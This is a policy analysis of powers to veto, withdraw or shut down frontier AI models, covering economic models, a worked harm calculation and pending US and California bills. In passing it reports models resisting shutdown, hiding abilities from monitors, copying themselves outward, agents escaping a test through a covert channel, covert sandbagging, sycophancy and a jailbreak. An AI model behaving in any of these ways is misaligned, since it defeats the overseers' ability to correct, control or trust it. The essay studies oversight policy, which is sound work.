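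Two papers coauthored by the economist Emeric Henry bear on these two cases. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) assumes that approval is final, which fits open weights. A company pays for the research, and an evaluator decides whether the results are good enough. If research is free and delay does no harm, an evaluator that commits to a standard in advance gets every decision right, whereas a company with more control over the process gets too many harmful products through.

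When research is expensive or delay is costly, the ranking tends to reverse. The evaluator sets too high a standard because it doesn't pay for the tests or count the company's gains from approval, so companies give up on good products. In the same analysis, an agency that weighs the company's interests along with the consumer's does better.

Testing an AI model costs far less than a drug trial and takes weeks instead of years, so AI seems closer to the case where a veto works well. But a leading model may have only a few months before a better one replaces it, so each week of delay costs its developer proportionally more.

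*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) describes a regulator that can reverse its decision, an assumption that suits hosted AI models. The regulator's confidence that the product is good rises or falls as evidence comes in. The ideal regulator abandons the product if confidence falls below one level, releases it if confidence rises above a higher one, and withdraws it if later evidence pushes confidence too low. In the paper's model, an unregulated company would release the product at once and never withdraw it.

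In their model, how strict a regulator should be depends on how much the public gains beyond the company's profit. If that gain is large, as with a vaccine, the regulator should be lenient about both approval and withdrawal, so that companies keep testing promising products. If it is small, the regulator should keep both standards at their ideal levels and use liability to discourage the company from testing poor products. The model assumes that withdrawal ends the harm, so its advice does not apply to AI weights that people have already downloaded.

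### A worked comparison

An invented example shows how much the persistence of harm matters. Suppose a dangerous model does harm h each day, and it takes 34 days to notice the danger and remove the model. After that, copies, distilled models and other leftovers still cause a share r of the daily harm. Rivals match the model's ability 180 days after the removal, and from then on withdrawal makes no difference.

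Without any power to act, the total is 214h. With withdrawal, it is 34h + 180rh. The table uses r = 0.1, a plausible figure for a hosted model, and r = 0.9 for an open-weight one. It also includes the case where tests have already revealed the danger and officials need only four days to remove the model.

| | r = 0.1 (hosted) | r = 0.9 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| No power to act | 214h | 214h |
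| Removal after 34 days | 52h (76% avoided) | 196h (8% avoided) |
| Removal after 4 days | 25h (88% avoided) | 193h (10% avoided) |
| Veto, if tests reveal the danger | 0 | 0 |

Acting a month sooner halves the harm from the hosted model but barely changes the total harm from the open-weight one. A government that tests hosted models and can remove them within days gets most of the benefit of a veto.

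But a veto works only against dangers that the tests reveal. If removal after 34 days avoids 76 percent of the harm from a hosted model, a veto without a later power would do better only if the tests caught more than 76 percent of the danger. For an open-weight model, the tests would need to catch only a little over 8 percent. A government can have both powers.

The result changes if one early event does most of the harm. Suppose that, in addition to the daily harm, someone uses the model on day 20 for an attack that does 1,000h of damage. Without a recall or withdrawal power, the total harm is 1,214h. Removal on day 34 is too late to prevent the attack, so it avoids only 13 percent of the total for the hosted model and about 1 percent for the open-weight one.

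Removal on day 4 would come before the attack. If r is also the chance that the attacker still succeeds, removal avoids about 90 percent of the expected harm from the hosted model but only 10 percent from the open-weight one. If the attack came on day 2, only a veto could have stopped it with either model.

The example leaves out the model's benefits, so it overstates the value of every kind of intervention. It also assumes that someone notices the danger within about a month, but it took far longer with the ignition switch.

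### The case for a veto

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and many coauthors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, argues that the most advanced models pose three special problems: dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and a model's abilities can spread widely through published weights, theft or imitation. The paper proposes safety standards, including risk assessment before deployment, and lists licensing among the ways a government could enforce them, without insisting on it.

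All three problems weaken an after-the-fact power in particular, because whoever holds it must catch what testers missed, among users trying to evade it, before the ability spreads. Much of this was a forecast in 2023. Events since spring 2026 have confirmed the part about spreading, at least for hacking.

The best-known defense of a veto now comes from Amodei, the head of an AI company. He compares leading models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He uses the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies new aircraft types, as his example for AI regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that qualified third parties test models above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other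 three. The government could then block a model or reverse its release, but only over those dangers.

Amodei had earlier opposed going so far. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have required useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency rules first. He changed his view because models such as Mythos Preview had made the risks concrete. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the same month, would likewise make developers answer to an agency with authority to act on test results.

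Amodei's argument is weakest on the aviation comparison. Certification works for airliners partly because regulators have decades of crash investigations and detailed engineering standards, which AI testers lack. He partly answers this by limiting the veto to four dangers, so testers need good measures only of those four. The limit also means his veto would not have stopped GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's pictures, for which withdrawal or repair worked reasonably well.

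### The case against a veto

Opponents say that approval takes too long. Henry and colleagues put the average for a drug at 12 years from pre-clinical testing to approval, and in the same essay Amodei himself worries that slow drug regulators will hold back medicines that AI helps discover. He thinks AI differs because its dangers arrive faster than those of other industries did.

A testing mandate already causes some delay. Warner's September proposal would give the government 45 days with a model whatever the results, so a veto would add time only when the tests went badly or officials asked for more time. Officials might ask often, since approving a model that then did harm could end their careers. The 45 days alone are about half the 93-day lead the best closed models recently had over the best open one.

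A veto would also block harmless models. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and testers catch 80 percent of them but wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest. They would flag 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about 70 percent of the blocked models would be harmless. The public would never see what it had lost, whereas officials who withdraw a safe model at least hear from its users, as Commerce did from nearly 150 security leaders in June.

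Tests also miss problems that appear only in wide use. An update that made GPT-4o flatter its users passed OpenAI's checks. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, before the agency grounded the rest. Such failures are a good reason to keep an after-the-fact power alongside a veto, but a weak reason to reject the veto, because tests still reveal other dangers.

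Some critics think a veto would mainly protect the companies that ask for it. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compared a veto to letting established drug companies design an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could pass. Anthropic sells hosted models and publishes no leading open ones, so a rule that stopped its open-weight competitors would help its business. The rule could still be right, but Anthropic's interest in it is a reason for people with no stake in the outcome to write the thresholds.

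The most serious worry is political abuse, because officials could use a veto to punish a developer they disliked or to demand that its model speak well of them. The June suspension makes this easy to imagine. Rozenshtein called the suspension letter "standardless," said it rested on disputed facts and personal conflicts, and noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the suspension by recalling that the Pentagon had already thrown Anthropic out.

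But the suspension was an after-the-fact action, so it is evidence against vague after-the-fact powers as well as vague vetoes. A veto gives officials more chances to misuse their power, because every developer needs the government's approval for every release. Under an after-the-fact power, a developer can at least show the public what the government wants to take away.

After-the-fact powers can discourage good products too. Ottaviani and Wickelgren found that a company may never launch a worthwhile product if it fears that the regulator will reverse the launch later, and that the regulator sometimes does better by promising not to reverse it. A developer deciding whether to build a business on a new model might well prefer clear approval before release to a permanent risk of being ordered to withdraw the model.

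The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* argues that governments rarely repeal regulations, so the case for waiting before an irreversible step also applies to the decision to regulate. A veto that expired after a few years unless the legislature renewed it would answer much of this objection.

### Hosting first, weights later

Staged release combines a power to withdraw models with a limited veto. The developer hosts a new model for a fixed period before publishing its weights, and officials can withdraw it at any time during that period. The developer doesn't need approval to host the model, but officials can veto publication of the weights because nobody can reverse that step.

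Hosting a model before publishing its weights combines the two lines of economic reasoning. The hosted stage produces the evidence from real use that Ottaviani and Wickelgren's regulator needs, and delaying publication preserves the choice that Arrow and Fisher wanted to keep open. In the worked example, a danger that appeared during the hosted stage would do 52h of harm instead of 196h. This arrangement would also remove the temptation to publish weights early to put the model beyond officials' reach.

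OpenAI voluntarily staged the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the largest in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent Brown University graduates had already built and published their own copy of the largest version, so the delay protected the public for less time than OpenAI had planned. Lawmakers could add a compulsory version to the House draft, which already requires a new risk report when a company publishes the weights of a model it has hosted. They would have to require the report before publication and let an official refuse permission to publish.

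The hosted stage would not reveal everything, because its users work within the model's safeguards. Testers would have to remove those safeguards and train the model further, as people who download the weights can, and then assess what it can do. Someone could also use the hosted stage to collect answers to train another model, although this would give them less than the full weights.

The best length of time to hold back a model's weights depends on how far behind other open models are. With those models four to seven months behind in hacking ability, holding back an American model's weights for a year would protect the public for only part of that time. Meanwhile, security teams that need a capable model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did in July, would have to use older or foreign ones.

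Small laboratories and universities would also need help, because hosting a large model for months costs more than uploading a file. A developer abroad could skip the hosted stage by publishing first on a site such as ModelScope. American officials could then do little more than ask the hubs within their reach not to host the model.

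## Shutdown powers now proposed, and what would make them work

The Commerce Department had to use an export law that Congress had written for other purposes to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5. Members of Congress, the state of California and a nonprofit have since proposed rules meant for dangerous AI models. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026, and any bill Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

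### SB 1047

Two years earlier, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have barred developers from training a covered model until they could "promptly enact a full shutdown." The duty applied only to copies and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it did not extend to other people's downloads. The state attorney general could have sued a company that broke the rules, but the bill did not create an official who could order a shutdown.

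Myrow's *California could be the first state to require standards* (August 2024) reported that the bill had divided both the technology industry and politicians. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did had become law.

### The Lieu-Moran bill

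Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. A company would have to comply if it offers such a system to others as a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year. If "such technology" means one particular model, a new model would be exempt in its first year, which the drafters probably did not intend.

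Covered companies would need the ability to stop the model from answering, cut off all users, block particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would write the detailed rules and would have to consider also requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

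The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, could order a company to use any of these abilities after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company gets no hearing before the order. It must preserve the weights and usage records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied, which CISA must then verify. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in effect meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request is considered denied. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

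The secretary can issue an order only after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds: a model resisting a shutdown, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and loss of control. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. So if the NSA tested a model and found that it could break into power stations, the secretary would have to wait for a covered incident outside testing before issuing an order.

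The bill might not have covered either of the events its sponsors cited to justify it, which were the Hugging Face break-in and Commerce's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The break-in began inside an OpenAI test. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they left the controlled environment, but OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was structured testing. The Fable 5 jailbreak came from Amazon's researchers and hurt nobody, so the secretary would probably have had no covered incident to act on. However, GPT-6 Astra's covertly poor work might well qualify as hiding its actions from a monitor, even though it did no physical harm.

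CISA could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the act's rules, including the requirement to have a shutdown capability, and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not afford to refuse for long. One that earns $30 billion a year takes in $82 million a day and would lose only about a quarter of that to the maximum fine. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is a stronger threat to the largest developers.

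Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress should pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He also said that, as written, it would not affect open-weight models, because people can change them freely after download. That may be slightly too strong, because the bill's definition covers any company that runs a large enough model for others. A cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting an open model might have to be able to switch off its own copy.

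### The Senate draft and the House outline

Senate negotiators want to act before a model is on sale. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. John Thune, the majority leader, is negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. In September they were still discussing how much power the government would get and who would run the safety tests, and they had not published a text.

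The draft would override state AI laws, which worried a coalition of advocacy groups. In a letter to Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published on September 16 (ARI, 2026), the groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and room for stricter state laws. Their list of minimum safeguards did not include a power to block or shut down models, although several signers had endorsed the Lieu-Moran bill.

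Three House members released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19 and are still writing the bill itself. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" and would leave states free to go further. Because the trigger is danger rather than past harm, a bad test result might be enough to meet it.

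### California's recommendations

After the summer's escapes, Newsom returned to the kill switch, an idea he had vetoed. In September he gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend ways to require one (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Their report, released on November 18, recommends that companies develop "verified" protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). It also recommends independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

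The legislature has not yet turned the recommendations into law. The two related bills Newsom signed this year, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start work on the recommendations when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California is in an unusually strong position for a state regulator because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. But if the Senate draft passed with its override of state laws, California might lose the power before using it.

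### The model act

On December 4 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for legislators, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before a company uses or deploys a dangerous kind of system, and would ban the most dangerous kinds. The bill's author, Hamza Chaudhry, had endorsed the Lieu-Moran bill in July.

The act would apply inside the developer's laboratory, because the tests would come before a system is "used." The summer's escapes started there, and the EU's withdrawal power does not clearly apply there. Banning a whole class of systems also means officials need not decide case by case whether a model is too dangerous, though they would still have to decide whether it belongs to the class. A company could dispute that decision as strongly as GM disputed whether its wheels were defective.

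### The proposals compared

The table omits the model act because the act relies on tests and a ban, and its published outline includes no separate shutdown order.

| | Lieu-Moran bill | Senate draft | California's recommendations | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident outside testing | A model judged unsafe before release | An emergency | None; the developer decides |
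| Evidence | Secretary's finding; no standard of proof | Under negotiation | Left to the legislature | None needed |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | The federal government; agency not settled | State officials | Developer, or a court if the state sued |
| Speed | As soon as practicable, with no prior hearing | Before the model is on sale | Immediate | Prompt |
| Partial measures | Slowing, blocking accounts, disabling abilities | Under negotiation | Left to the legislature | None required |
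| Court review | D.C. Circuit, after the order | Federal court | Left to the legislature | Through the state's lawsuit |
| Open-weight models | Outside the bill, except perhaps hosted copies | Under negotiation | Left to the legislature | Only copies the developer controls |

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for corporate risk managers, criticized California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" for not specifying what evidence would be enough, but it relied on summaries. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had doubted the legality of Commerce's June order, praised California's full report for its detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns. Any bill that turns the recommendations into law still needs to specify what evidence is enough, because officials will be deciding in a hurry and with incomplete evidence.

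### An off switch tested before release

Developers of hosted models can already turn them off, as Anthropic did within hours. Nobody outside the companies knows whether a shutdown reaches everywhere the model runs. A drill before launch could time the cutoff separately for the developer's app, its API, the cloud companies that resell the model and the developer's own staff. Bureau of AI recommends writing down who can disable each system, how long it takes and what else stops working, then practicing the shutdown.

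The switch also has to work on a model that resists shutdown. Chaudhry said in July that in controlled tests, advanced models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The drill should cut the model off at the servers, not rely on it to follow an instruction to stop.

The Lieu-Moran bill does not clearly require any of this. CISA would verify a shutdown only after ordering one, and the standards it must publish on how to shut a model down would be voluntary. CISA could still require a drill in its binding rules, and California's use of the word "verified" suggests something similar.

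A drill takes engineers' time, but a company with $500 million in revenue can afford that, and before launch there are no customers to disconnect. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the Lieu-Moran bill, argued that developers who can stop their agents will win customers from those who cannot. That is plausible when the customers are banks and hospitals, though he offered no evidence.

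Developers of open-weight models have a more serious complaint. Nobody can shut down a downloaded copy, so a law that required a working off switch for every release would effectively ban publishing weights. SB 1047 avoided this by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control. The same limit would suit a new law, but it would not cover downloaded copies and would give companies a reason to publish weights to escape regulation. Staged release would close that gap, because the developer would first offer the model only as a hosted service and officials would then decide whether it could publish the weights.

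### Logs and customer records

With better records of its customers' nationality, Anthropic could have kept most of its American customers connected to Fable 5 in June. A contact list would also let a developer warn the businesses that depend on a model, and logs would help it trace people who had used a jailbreak.

The Lieu-Moran bill requires a company to preserve its records only once it receives an order. By then the company may already have deleted the logs from the relevant week. A minimum retention period, set in advance, would fix that.

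Storing chatbot conversations and checking users' identities would threaten privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, so stored conversations would attract hackers and curious officials. Checking everyone's passport would also exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A sensible law would require much less. Companies already hold billing details for their business customers, so they can warn those customers without new checks. They could verify identity only for the riskiest functions, such as advanced hacking, and delete ordinary logs after a few months. They could also search the logs themselves, with officials seeing more only if a court allowed it.

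Customer records work best when customers are honest. The distillers who used fraudulent Claude accounts would presumably have given false identities too, so records would have slowed them down but not stopped them.

### Fallback models for critical users

Some customers can't be without a model for even a day. If a hospital uses a model to decide which patients a specialist sees first, an overnight shutdown could hurt people, and officials who know this will hesitate to order a shutdown. The hospital could name a replacement in advance, such as an older model from the same developer or a rival's model, and test it on its own cases.

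The Lieu-Moran bill requires CISA to consider backup systems and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but it puts the duty on the company that sells the model. A hospital that uses the model knows better than that company what depends on it, but can prepare a replacement only if it knows which model its software uses.

Keeping a second model ready costs money, and most customers do not need one. A law could require fallbacks only for services such as hospitals, power grids and emergency calls. Fallbacks would also help developers, because a regulator can more safely allow a slightly risky model if it could be withdrawn later with little disruption.

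Older models don't help if they have the same fault, and the previous model may be almost as good at hacking as the newest one. But a customer who needs a model to sort referrals can often use a much weaker one.

### Restriction before removal

Commerce's order cut off everyone from Mythos 5, including vetted American defenders. X, by contrast, eventually blocked the edits that undressed real people and left the rest of Grok running. A regulator that can restrict one function, one group of accounts or one country can act sooner, because a mistake would do less harm.

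For agents, a restriction can be narrower still. *California will need more than a 'kill switch'* (2026), an opinion piece in the Santa Monica Daily Press, argued that the state should also regulate what people authorize AI agents to do on their behalf. If an agent may read a company's files but not send anything outside, officials may never need to shut down the model behind it. The piece cited a finding by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel their designers had not intended. Permissions can fail too, so someone has to monitor whether agents stay within them.

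Officials who start with mild measures may stop there. Neither X's first limit on Grok's image tool nor Waymo's school bus update fixed the problem. A restriction should therefore become a withdrawal on a set date unless the developer shows, through tests run by outsiders, that the problem is gone. Where a single incident could kill thousands, officials should be able to go straight to withdrawal. The Lieu-Moran bill allows this, since it requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident.

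### Published reasons and a time limit

Lutnick's letter did not describe the jailbreak or state what would get Fable 5 back on the market, so customers had to rely on leaks to work out what had happened. The Lieu-Moran bill would improve on this somewhat by requiring the secretary to report to Congress on the incident, the finding and the action ordered. However, it sets no deadline for the report and does not require it to be public. It also exempts what companies submit from freedom of information laws.

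Officials have good reasons for some secrecy, since publishing a jailbreak would let anyone use it. Without revealing the method, they can still say what kind of danger they found, how severe they consider it, whether other models share it, and what the developer must do to have the order lifted. Judges and members of Congress could see the rest in private.

Reasons alone will not stop an official who wants to punish a company. Under the Lieu-Moran bill, a company's case in the D.C. Circuit could end without a ruling, as the lawsuit over Fable 5 did. A law could make each order expire after, say, 14 days unless a court extended it, with the government bearing the burden of proof. An order issued out of a grudge would then have to survive a hearing within weeks. Safety officials will object that two weeks is little time to build a case about a new kind of danger. They could ask the court to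 apply a lower standard of proof to the first extension than to later ones.

### From a test result to an order

Under most American arrangements so far, one office tests a model and another has the power to act against it, as with CAISI and Commerce's export bureau over Fable 5. The Lieu-Moran bill would give that power to Homeland Security, which would do no testing. The bill would also rule out test results as a trigger for using the power.

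The simplest fix is to put every power in one agency, as NHTSA does. One objection is that developers would hide things from testers who could shut them down. Another is that testers who expect to be blamed for the next disaster would overestimate the danger. The first objection is strong where testing is voluntary.

Testing and the power to restrict or withdraw models can stay with separate bodies if the law requires the agency with that power to respond to test results. When a test crosses a published threshold, the testers would have to send the result to the agency within a few days. The agency would then have to restrict the model, withdraw it, or have an official sign a written explanation of why it was doing neither. Developers would have less reason to fear testers who could not make these decisions, and a compulsory testing law would remove developers' option to stay silent.
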